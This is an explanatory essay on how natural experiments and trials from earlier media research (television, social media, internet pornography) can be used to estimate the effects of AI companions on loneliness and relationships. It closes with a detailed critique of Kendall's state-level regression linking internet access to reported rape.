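# Inferring the Social Effects of AI Companions from Natural Experiments on Earlier Media

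## AI companions and the methods used to study earlier media

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Among those sold as companions, Replika gives each customer an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters, mentors, therapists and lovers, many of them created by other users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) cites 2024 figures of more than 30 million registered users for Replika and around 3.5 million daily visitors for Character.AI. Other people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purposes. Do and colleagues included both kinds when they searched Google Play for apps that could serve as companions, and ended with 79 that had at least a million downloads each.

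Parents and lawmakers want to know how AI companions affect people's friendships, partnerships and wellbeing. Economists have asked similar questions about broadband, internet pornography, violent films and games, smartphones and social media. Many of their studies rest on natural experiments, which are events outside the researcher's control that change some people's exposure to a medium for reasons unrelated to the outcomes being studied. For example, a telephone company might bring broadband to one valley in 2001 and the next in 2003 because of where its cables already ran. For two years, people in the two valleys have different internet access for a reason unrelated to how many friends they have.

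### How many people use them

The share of people who use AI companions depends heavily on how a pollster words the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share who seek emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, and the share who seek companionship falls from 7% to 1%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

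Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. It counted any adult who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of these users had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two polls nearly agree when their questions match.

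Figures for teenagers vary even more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few months earlier, the non-profit Common Sense Media asked 1,060 teenagers of the same ages about "AI companions" and found that 72% had used one at least once. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gave respondents a definition that included ChatGPT or Claude when someone uses them as companions. In slides on that survey, Robb, who co-wrote the report, gives a lower figure of 33% for teenagers who used companions for social interaction and relationships.

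Newer surveys of young people also point to about a third, though their questions differ. In March 2026, Common Sense Media polled 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI. Of those users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the largest recent figure, reporting that 77% of American teenagers had used AI in their free time, 47% of them at least weekly. That figure is the least useful here because it counts ordinary chatbots and companions together.

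Even among users of one service, the share who count as using AI for companionship depends on how researchers measure it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. When participants had to pick one main reason for using it, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% wrote of a friend, a companion or a romantic partner. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. In their next survey, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped the single-choice question and had people rate each use separately, because the uses so often went together. Researchers who estimate the effect of "using an AI companion" therefore need to specify which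 of these groups they mean.

### Why users and non-users are a poor comparison

The most obvious study design compares people who use AI companions with people who don't. The March 2026 census from Common Sense Media allows a similar comparison, though for AI of all kinds. In it, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. This gap could arise even if AI did no harm, because a lonely child has more reason to talk to a chatbot. In the same survey, lonelier AI users were more likely to have discussed their feelings with it (45% against 31%). Social scientists call this selection, meaning that people sort themselves into the group of users according to the outcome being studied. When the outcome (here, loneliness) drives the exposure (AI use), they call it reverse causation.

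A third factor, called a confounder, may also influence both exposure and outcome and so produce a misleading association. For example, someone who moves to a new city can lose their friends and have long evenings to spend with a chatbot. Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, accept that their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Common Sense Media gives the same warning about its figures.

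A hypothetical example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose an AI companion has no effect on loneliness in a town of 1,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean greater loneliness, 200 lonely residents score 50 and the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely residents and a tenth of the others use the companion.

- The 180 users are 100 lonely people and 80 others, and their average score is (100 × 50 + 80 × 30) ÷ 180 = 41.1.
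- The 820 non-users are 100 lonely people and 720 others, and their average score is (100 × 50 + 720 × 30) ÷ 820 = 32.4.

Users score almost nine points lonelier than non-users, even though the product has no effect. If the companion instead lowered every user's loneliness score by five points, the users' average would fall to 36.1, which is still nearly four points above the non-users' average. A naive reader would conclude that the companion was harmful, although it had helped every user.

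Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, for example by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users. They cannot adjust this way for unmeasured differences, which may bias results in different directions. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller offline social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main use, which would make users seem to be doing worse. Chatbot use in general is more common among people with higher incomes, which would tend to make users seem to be doing better. In the tables of Pew Research Center (2026), 66% of upper-income American adults used chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Following the same people over time shows the order of events, but someone may take up a companion in the week of a break-up, and either could explain their sadness the next month. People who dislike a companion also stop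 using it, so a survey of current users leaves them out.

Economists have four common ways around the problem. Each relies on a source of variation in use that people did not choose.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a companion app launches in one province, but a licensing dispute keeps it out of the neighbouring one. Before the launch the average loneliness score is 34 in the first province and 33 in the second. A year later the scores are 37 and 35.

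A comparison of the provinces after the launch gives a difference of 2 points. A comparison of the first province with its own past gives 3. Both are suspect, because the provinces differed to begin with and because loneliness was rising in both. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the exposed group minus the change in the unexposed group over the same period:

(37 − 34) − (35 − 33) = 3 − 2 = 1 point.

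The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the provinces and any change that both went through, so the provinces can start from different levels. The method requires parallel trends, the assumption that without the launch the score in the first province would also have risen by 2 points. Nobody can observe this because the launch did happen, so researchers look at earlier years. If loneliness was already rising by one point a year more in the first province than in the second, the whole estimate is due to that earlier trend, not the app. Parallel trends before the launch make the assumption more believable, but a factory closing in one province in the same year will still violate the assumption.

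Comparing whole regions creates two other difficulties. Researchers cannot tell from a province's average which individuals changed, and inferring individual behaviour from it is the ecological fallacy. And if people in one province have friends in the other, the launch may also affect the comparison group, which statisticians call interference.

### Instrumental variables

Some events only make people more likely to use a companion. For example, a phone company might give a free companion subscription to customers whose account numbers end in an odd digit. In this hypothetical case, 30% of customers with odd numbers use a companion, compared with 10% of those with even numbers. The average loneliness score is 33 in the odd group and 34 in the even group.

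The account number is an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing exposure. Its effect on use, here 20 percentage points, is the first stage. The 1-point fall in loneliness is an average over the whole odd group, most of whom did not change their behaviour. If the subscription worked only through the people it brought in, the effect per person brought in is the effect of the instrument on the outcome divided by its effect on use:

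−1 ÷ 0.20 = −5 points.

This figure describes some customers and not others. About 10% would have used a companion under either kind of account number, and about 70% ignored the free offer. The estimate is for the remaining 20%, who use a companion if it is free and otherwise do not. Economists call them compliers, and the estimate a local average treatment effect. The people who sought a companion out and paid for it may be the loneliest and the most attached, and they are exactly the people about whom the −5 carries no information. (The arithmetic also takes for granted that no contrary customer avoids companions because of the offer.)

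An instrument must meet two conditions. It must be unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, as the last digit of an account number plausibly is, and it must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose that the free subscription came with extra data, which customers used for video calls to their friends. If those calls lowered the group's average loneliness by half a point, dividing by the first stage of 0.20 would produce an error of 2.5 points. A smaller first stage makes the error larger. With a first stage of 2 percentage points, a stray effect of a tenth of a point becomes an error of 5 points, as large as the whole estimate above. Readers should therefore look for the first stage before looking at the result.

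### Sudden timing shocks

When everyone is exposed at once, there may be no separate region or set of accounts to serve as a comparison group. Researchers can instead compare people before and after a sudden change. Companies change AI companions overnight, sometimes drastically. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to the older GPT-4o, which some of them regarded as a friend.

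An interrupted time series estimates the effect of an event by comparing what happened afterward with a forecast based on the earlier trend. Suppose the average loneliness score among a service's users is 41.0 and has been falling by 0.1 a week when the company withdraws a feature. On that trend, the next week's score would be 40.9. If the actual score is 43.0, the estimated effect is an increase of 2.1 points. The forecast takes the place of a comparison group, so any error in the forecast carries over into the estimate.

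The main danger is that something else happened in the same week, such as the start of the school term or an alarming news story. A control series helps to account for this. If users of a similar service that changed nothing were 0.6 points above their own forecast that week, the estimate drops to 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. Do and colleagues used this design to study 30 such changes, comparing posts from Reddit forums for each companion service with posts from other forums as controls. Advance notice causes a different problem. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to minors in late November, so those users had weeks to react before the change. The method is also most reliable close to the date, since after six months the forecast from the old trend is little better than a guess.

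### Random assignment

Random assignment by a researcher gives the cleanest variation in companion use. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns 500 of them to receive a companion for a month. On average, the two groups will be alike in loneliness and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the average loneliness score ends at 32.5 in the companion group and 34.0 in the other group, the difference is −1.5 points. At the moment of assignment, chance is the only other possible explanation for such a difference.

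People do not always do as the coin decides. Perhaps 75% of the first group open the app, while 15% of the second find a companion for themselves. Dropping those who never opened it would be a mistake, because the people who remain have again selected themselves. Researchers normally compare the groups as the coin formed them. The result, −1.5 here, is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering, encouraging or denying something, whether or not people complied. Legislators often need this figure, since not everyone obeys a law that forbids a sale. To estimate the effect of use itself, researchers use the coin as an instrument: −1.5 ÷ (0.75 − 0.15) = −2.5 points. This estimate again describes only the people whose use the assignment changed.

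### Comparing effects and knowing what a study could find

Studies of wellbeing use dozens of scales whose points are not equivalent, so researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If a loneliness scale has an SD of 10, a fall of 1.5 points is 0.15 SD. A rise of 0.3 points on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2 is also 0.15 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.15 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile. Comparisons in SDs can mislead when studies recruit different groups. A study that recruits only lonely people will have less spread in its scores, perhaps an SD of 6, so the same 1.5-point fall becomes 0.25 SD.

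Every estimate also carries a standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth that chance alone produces. For two groups of 500 and an SD of 10 it is 10 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.63 points. From it comes the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find:

MDE = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. At the usual 5% level, researchers call a result statistically significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all estimates would fall short of the threshold by chance. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of estimates would reach the threshold. This 80% chance of detecting the effect is the study's power.

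For the trial above, the MDE is 2.8 × 0.63 = 1.8 points, or 0.18 SD. If the true effect were 1.5 points, the trial would detect it only about two times in three, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect of that size. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. An estimate from this trial is significant only if it is at least about 1.24 points, so if the true effect were 0.5 points, every significant result would overstate its size at least twofold.

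Lowering the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 0.18 to 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 people in each group, and lowering it to 0.05 SD takes about 6,270. Low uptake increases the required sample further, because dividing by the first stage enlarges the standard error along with the estimate. When an instrument shifts use by 20 percentage points, a study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone complied. Suppose some event raised companionship use among American adults by 4 percentage points, as much as Pew's entire figure, and companionship changed each new user's loneliness by 0.2 SD. The average over all adults would change by 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 SD. A study would need about 245,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and a survey the size of Pew's would almost always miss it.

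## Deciding which effect to measure

Any of these designs can produce a sound estimate of the wrong quantity. *What is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) urges researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, in terms that don't depend on a statistical model. For AI companions, a complete estimand specifies the change in exposure, the alternative to it, the people concerned and the period. "The effect of AI companions on loneliness" specifies none of these and could refer to at least five quantities.

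### Five effects and the decisions that depend on them

A legislature considering a ban needs to know the effect of availability, which is how a population in which anyone can get a companion differs from the same population in which nobody can. In 2026 the California Senate passed one such ban, a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

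Availability also affects people who never open the app. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 residents take up a companion and each becomes 0.05 SD lonelier. Because they go out less, 200 of their friends, none of them users, become 0.01 SD lonelier. The average for the town rises by

(100 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.01) ÷ 1,000 = 0.007 SD.

More than a quarter of this effect comes from the friends, and a trial that measured only the users would miss that share. Something similar happens with social media. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the value people place on alternative apps rises more when everyone loses TikTok than when they alone give it up.

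An age limit mainly delays first use, so lawmakers writing one need to know how starting to use a companion affects people below the limit. The GUARD Act, which the US Senate Judiciary Committee passed in April 2026, would ban AI companions for minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Trials that give a companion to new users, such as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), come closest to measuring this effect, though volunteers may respond differently from 14-year-olds. A new age limit also takes companions away from children who already have them, and the effect of losing a companion is separate from the effect of starting to use one.

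A usage cap shortens use without ending it, so its effect depends on how the last hour of daily use affects heavy users, which may differ from how the first hour does. New York and Washington already have a milder requirement, a reminder every three hours during long conversations that the user is talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

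Evidence on the effect of extra use is hard to find, even in large trials. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial in which UK adults had 21 sessions with a chatbot over four weeks and another in which they had a single session. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of extra use.

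Within each trial, however, Kirk and colleagues did randomly assign people to one of five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. This gives the effect of a design feature, which lawmakers need to know when they write design rules. Several US states, for example, now forbid chatbots to simulate romance with children. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. But attachment peaked at moderate warmth. A rule that replaced the warmest version with a moderate one could therefore increase attachment, so the estimand has to specify both versions.

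Everyone in these trials talked to an AI, so comparing versions cannot show whether any version is better than no AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises the same problem with two of the strongest studies of whether companions replace human company, neither of which had a group without AI.

Finally, a company that plans to close a service needs to know how losing a companion affects users, and what effect the notice or farewell it offers has. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Over the two weeks, the 14-day group became 0.10 SD less lonely relative to the one-day group. Uneven dropout weakens this comparison, since about a quarter of the one-day group left before the end, compared with about a seventh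 of the 14-day group.

A 0.10 SD fall in loneliness when people stop using ChatGPT does not imply that starting to use it makes people 0.10 SD lonelier. Stopping had a larger effect on people who had held their accounts for longer, and new users have no such history. The 14-day group was also still less lonely two weeks after getting access back, whereas its loneliness should have begun to return if stopping simply reversed the effect of starting. Its members reported using AI less than before, which may explain why the improvement lasted.

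A paid break from a tool that most participants used for productivity is also unlike the permanent loss of a friend. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

### Counting what companion time replaces

All five effects depend partly on what people would otherwise have done with their time. The day has only 24 hours, a limit that Mekary and Ding (2019), in *Isotemporal Substitution as the Gold Standard Model for Physical Activity Epidemiology*, say research on daily activity long left out of its models. The accounting for a companion is:

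net effect = value of companion time − sum of (share of that time taken from each activity × value of that activity).

Suppose someone spends an hour a day with a companion, and the direct benefit is 0.02 SD of wellbeing. The hour replaces 40 minutes of video, 10 minutes of sleep and 10 minutes of company. A daily hour of video is worth nothing, an hour of sleep 0.06 SD and an hour of company 0.10 SD. (These values are invented.) The net effect is

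0.02 − (40/60 × 0 + 10/60 × 0.06 + 10/60 × 0.10) = 0.02 − 0.027 = −0.007 SD.

If the hour replaced only video, the net effect would be +0.02 SD. Equally helpful conversations can therefore leave one person better off and another worse off, depending on what they replace. With these values, losing 12 minutes of company a day would cancel the benefit, even if sleep did not change.

Researchers have measured how much of the time people spent on older media came from each of their other activities. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a 1959 survey of two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in that town watched for 100 minutes a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading and watching films, and 13 fewer sleeping.

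The value of the activities a medium displaces is harder to measure, and it differs between people. Using the staggered arrival of television in American cities, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an extra year of television before starting school raised children's later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. The gains on verbal, reading and general knowledge tests were largest for groups including children whose families mainly spoke a language other than English and those whose mothers had not finished high school. They concluded that the effect probably depends on how educational the displaced activities were. By the same logic, an AI companion may do more good, or less harm, to someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

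Goodman and colleagues paid people to use social media less and tracked their phones. Offline activities took up 39% of the time people cut from Facebook and 29% of the time they cut from Instagram. The result helped the researchers' client, Meta, which was arguing in an antitrust case that it competed for users' time with offline activities as well as other apps. But Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, also found substantial shifts to offline activities after blocking Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. "Offline" may mean dinner with friends or an hour awake in bed, which have very different values in the formula.

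Researchers who have time diaries but no experiment can use regression to model the exchange of one activity for another. *Device-measured sedentary behaviour and anxiety symptoms during adolescence* held total time constant and left sedentary time out of the model, so each remaining coefficient described replacing sedentary time with an equal amount of another activity. A similar model could estimate the difference in outcomes associated with replacing an hour of human company with an hour of AI companion use, but it would not remove selection bias.

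The accounting also assumes that a minute with the companion replaces a minute of something else. Some participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers. A question that takes a chatbot 20 seconds to answer might have started a ten-minute conversation with a person, and a study that counted only minutes of AI use would underestimate the lost conversation time.

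### Four mechanisms and how to tell them apart

Companions may also change how people feel without changing how they spend their time. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) sets out four possible mechanisms, two involving feelings and two involving social life, before a French trial of daily personal conversations with AI.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Outcomes that would reveal it |
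|---|---|---|
| Support | People put their worries into words and get useful responses | Loneliness and depression fall; life satisfaction rises |
| Rumination | People dwell on problems without resolving them | Loneliness and depression rise; life satisfaction stalls or falls |
| Complement | People cope better and engage more with others | Fewer meals alone, more meetings with friends and relatives |
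| Substitution | AI becomes an easier option than other people | More meals alone, fewer meetings with friends and relatives |

A mechanism from the first pair can operate alongside one from the second. Someone might feel supported by an AI companion and still see less of their friends, so they would feel less lonely but eat more meals alone. A study that measured only loneliness would miss the reduced contact with friends.

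Rumination and substitution are harder to separate, because either could lead to the other. In Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), Fréget suggests that AI conversations may prolong rumination and so make people less inclined to go out. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) reports that the trial found both more loneliness and more dinners alone, but the trial surveyed people only at the beginning and end, so which came first is unknown. Zhao and colleagues also surveyed people midway, and found that more socialising after one week accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. That analysis was exploratory, and how much people socialised was not randomly assigned.

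Two popular measures, how pleasant people find their AI conversations and how much money they would demand to give up AI for a week, do little to show whether AI companions help them. According to Osmonbekov, people in the French trial rated their AI conversations as pleasant even as their loneliness rose. Fréget and colleagues expected that the sum people demanded might rise whether the AI offered support or encouraged rumination.

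### Choosing outcomes

Fréget and colleagues measured loneliness partly with the UCLA-3, a short version of a scale from the University of California, Los Angeles. It asks how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Each answer scores from 1 ("hardly ever") to 3 ("often"), for a total of 3 to 9. Loneliness can change within two weeks. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial of 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely over the two weeks, while a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal.

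The UCLA-3 can mislead because users may count the chatbot as companionship and score as less lonely without seeing anyone more often. People who already score 3, the lowest possible score, cannot improve. Relief right after a conversation is also a poor substitute for the scale. UBC News (2026) reports that chatting with the bot reduced the students' negative mood but not their loneliness. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations improved mood briefly but had no discernible benefit for social or emotional health.

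Life satisfaction, which the French trial measured with one question on a scale from 0 to 10, covers more of what people care about. It can change within a month, but it also responds to work, money and health, which can hide a small effect. Fréget and colleagues planned for a minimum detectable effect of 0.06 SD. If the scale has an SD of 2, that is 0.12 points, equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point in the same direction.

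Changes in behaviour may be easier to detect than their consequences. A study would need about 353,000 people in each group to detect the net effect of −0.007 SD in the example above. If daily minutes of company have an SD of 60, the loss of 10 minutes a day is a change of 0.17 SD, which a study could detect with about 565 people in each group.

Participants in the French trial reported how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past seven days, and how many times they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. Both counts can change within a week or two. The number of meals eaten alone depends heavily on living arrangements and remote work, and it doesn't capture a family dinner that someone spends typing to an AI companion. The number of meetings gives a coffee and a weekend away equal weight. It is also prone to interference, since a person who cancels a meeting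 lowers a friend's count too.

Stated preferences can give an even earlier signal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that after 28 days of brief personal conversations with ChatGPT, participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for discussing them with an AI had risen by 11.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that stated preferences may not match behavior.

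Partner satisfaction could also shift within weeks, but only people with a partner can report it. Suppose 90 people rate their relationship 8 out of 10 and another 10 rate theirs 3, for an average of 7.5. If AI companions lead the unhappy 10 to separate, the average among those who still have a partner rises to 8.0, even though nobody's relationship has improved. In each survey, Fréget and colleagues ask about satisfaction only if the respondent has a partner at the time, so their results could contain this error. Researchers can guard against it by following everyone who had a partner at the start and counting separations as an outcome.

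The number of dates single people go on might change within weeks or months. That number can fall because people give up on dating or because they find a partner, so a study should also record new relationships.

Marriage takes much longer to respond. Many couples who marry this year met before either had used an AI companion, and a 15-year-old who starts using one now may not marry for another ten or fifteen years. Annual figures can also make a delay in marriage look like a decline. If every couple due to marry from 2027 onward waited one more year, there would be no weddings in 2027 and the usual number in 2028, but nobody would stay single as a result.

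Births lag at least nine months behind any change in behaviour, and the lag could be years if companions keep people from meeting a partner. The number of births can also fall because fewer people are of childbearing age. Official registers count births and marriages far more completely than any survey could, but they do not record who used a companion, so researchers who rely on published totals would have to compare whole regions.

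## Regional comparisons and the claim that internet pornography reduced rape

In *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (2007), Todd Kendall, an economist then at Clemson University, compared American states and found that reported rape fell faster where home internet access grew faster. He concluded that some men were probably using online pornography instead of committing rape. The claim had spread well before the 2007 version. In a 2006 column for Slate, the economist Steven Landsburg wrote that the internet offered "50 natural experiments" because it caught on at different times in different states.

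In economic terms, pornography and rape could be complements, if pornography arouses men or weakens their inhibitions, or substitutes, if it gives them sexual release. Laboratory studies had mostly shown pornography to male students and then measured their attitudes. Kendall objected that such studies could detect only the first effect, because researchers do not usually allow sexual activity in the laboratory. The internet offered a test outside the laboratory because it made pornography cheaper for everyone and much easier to hide for teenagers living with their parents.

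### The simplest comparison

Kendall had no data on who watched pornography, so he used the share of households in each state with home internet access as a stand-in, taken from census surveys in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2003. Nationally, that share rose from 29% to 60%. With the 50 states and the District of Columbia in four survey years, he had at most 204 observations. His outcome was the number of rapes that police reported to the FBI.

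He first split the states into 26 where access grew quickly and 25 where it grew slowly, then used difference-in-differences to compare how the average rate of reported rape per 100,000 residents changed in each group.

| | 1995 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick adopters | 33.6 | 28.9 | −4.7 |
| Slow adopters | 42.3 | 39.8 | −2.5 |
| Difference | −8.7 | −10.9 | −2.2 |

The gap between the groups barely moved between 1990 and 1995, from 8.4 to 8.7, which supports the assumption of parallel trends, but the longer record supports it less. The gap was 11.6 in 1980, so it narrowed by 3.2 points during the 1980s, when hardly anyone had the internet at home. Whatever caused that shift was strong enough to produce the later change of 2.2. The result also depends on the final year. Kendall reports a relative fall of 0.28 a year up to 2003 but only 0.13 a year up to 2002, or about 0.9 in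 total, so more than half of the estimated effect appeared in a single year.

The first stage was also small. In Kendall's 2006 draft of *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, home internet access in 2003 was 62.4% among the quick adopters and 58.8% among the slow ones, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The draft divided by this small difference to estimate that 10 points more access reduced rape by 17.5%. At that rate, the growth of access from almost nothing to 60% would have prevented more than 100% of reported rapes. The 2007 version omits this calculation.

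### The regression and its checks

Kendall's main estimate comes from a regression that compares each state with itself over time. State fixed effects remove permanent differences between states, and year fixed effects remove changes common to all states in a given year. The regression also adjusts for the age and sex of the population and for 13 other variables, including police numbers, poverty and beer consumption. It estimates more than 80 coefficients from 204 observations.

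The coefficient on internet access was −0.730, with a standard error of 0.254. Because the outcome is the logarithm of the rape rate, a 10-percentage-point increase in access corresponds to a roughly 7.3% lower rate of reported rape, or about 6,800 fewer reports nationally at the 2003 level.

Controls cannot account for every difference between states, so Kendall looked for patterns that his theory predicted and other explanations did not. If internet access were a proxy for better policing or a stronger economy, for example, other crimes should have fallen as well. He found no statistically significant relationship between internet access and either violent or property crime overall. Of 18 further categories of arrest, only two showed a significant relationship. Arrests for prostitution fell, which he thought fitted the theory, and police recorded more juvenile runaways. Arrests for other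 sex crimes did not change detectably.

This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the estimates for other crimes are imprecise. The 2006 draft gives a coefficient of −0.206 for murder, but the data are compatible with anything from about −1.15 to +0.73, a range that includes an effect as large as the one on rape.

Kendall also found that, in the 1980s, the correlation between rape and other violent crime was only 0.15 after removing state and year effects and adjusting for the controls. Other violent crime therefore accounted for about 2% of the remaining variation in rape, so a hidden cause could easily have reduced rape without affecting the other crimes much.

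Kendall tested the second prediction, about age, using arrests and found a significant effect only for males aged 15 to 19, the group whose access to pornography had changed most. He describes the estimates for men over 30 as positive, but his table has negative ones for ages 35 to 39 and 45 to 49. Relative to each group's arrest rate, the estimated effect for men in their late forties (−2.68) is nearly as large as the one for teenagers (−2.90), but it is far less certain because so few men that age were arrested.

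The estimate for teenagers is also implausibly large. It implies that a 10-percentage-point increase in internet access reduced their rape arrests by 29%, so the national increase of 31 points would have eliminated about 90% of those arrests.

Kendall expected a larger effect where young men outnumbered young women. In the 17 states with the highest ratio of males to females aged 15 to 24, a 10-percentage-point increase in internet access was associated with 15% less rape, while the other two groups of 17 states showed increases in rape that were not statistically significant. The contrast nearly disappears in the full regression, where the estimated reduction is about 6.5% in a state at the 25th percentile of the ratio and 7.5% in one at the 75th. Males made up 51.1% of young people in the first of those states and 51.9% in the second, so Kendall's theory would predict little difference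 between them.

### Why computers seemed to increase rape

The same regression has a result that Kendall did not discuss. The coefficient on the share of households with a home computer is +0.641, so 10 points more computer ownership goes with about 6.4% *more* reported rape. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, made the point in its deliberately absurd title, *access to a computer at home appears to CAUSE rape*. By 2003 about 87% of households with a computer also had the internet, so a rise of 10 points in computer ownership would normally come with a rise of 8.7 points in internet access. The combined effect is

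10 × 0.641 − 8.7 × 0.730 = 6.41 − 6.35 = +0.06%,

which is practically zero. The pseudonymous blogger Falstaff raised the same objection in *Don't buy a computer, but if you do* (2006), and both critics asked for the regression to be run again without computers.

The sum assumes that people get the internet by buying a computer, but many households connected one they already had. In Kendall's data, internet access varied more within states than computer ownership did, with standard deviations of 12 and 7 percentage points. A rise of one standard deviation in each would imply a change in rape of −8.8 + 4.5 = −4.3%. Kendall's headline figure of a 7.3% decline applies only when internet access grows by 10 points and computer ownership stays the same.

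More seriously, the data may not be enough to separate the effects of internet access and computer ownership. Statisticians call variables collinear when they rise and fall together. If internet access and computer ownership always rose by the same amount, coefficients of −0.730 and +0.641 would predict exactly the same rape rates as coefficients of −0.089 and zero, because only their sum would matter. The two did not move in perfect step, so their effects could be estimated separately, but only from the few cases where they diverged. Survey errors therefore matter a great deal, especially in small states, where the survey reached few households.

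Kendall's 2006 draft suggests this may have happened often. It reports coefficients for both the internet and computers on 11 outcomes, ranging from robbery to divorce, and the two have opposite signs for 10 of them. For prostitution arrests, the coefficients are −6.855 for the internet and +6.512 for computers. It is hard to see why computers and internet connections would have opposite effects on nearly everything, whereas collinearity readily produces such pairs.

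Collinearity does not by itself bias a coefficient, and the standard error already reflects the difficulty of separating the variables. Kendall also had a reason to control for computers, which was to avoid attributing to the internet the effects of better police technology or the traits of people who buy new devices early. Still, a result estimated with such a control should also hold without it.

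### Trying every set of controls

The 2007 version includes a test of this kind. Kendall kept the age and sex variables and the fixed effects and ran the regression with every possible subset of the 13 other controls, for a total of 2¹³ = 8,192 regressions. Computer ownership is one of the 13, so half of the regressions, 4,096, leave it out.

All 8,192 coefficients on internet access were negative, so the direction of the result does not depend on controlling for computers, contrary to what a reader of the two blog posts might expect. The average coefficient was −0.31, less than half the headline figure, and only 31% were significant at the 95% level. Kendall does not report separate results for the half of the regressions that omit computers, so it is possible that none of those coefficients were significant.

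Kendall replied that earlier research on crime justifies many of the controls, so a regression that leaves out prisons, police and income deserves less weight than one that includes them. That is reasonable, but his list of controls supported by earlier research does not include home computers. The 8,192 negative coefficients are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same 204 observations and all omit any cause that Kendall did not measure. According to *Smut, rape, and premature conclusions* (2007), Steven Levitt, who had taught Kendall, also worried about factors that drive both internet adoption and the decline in rape.

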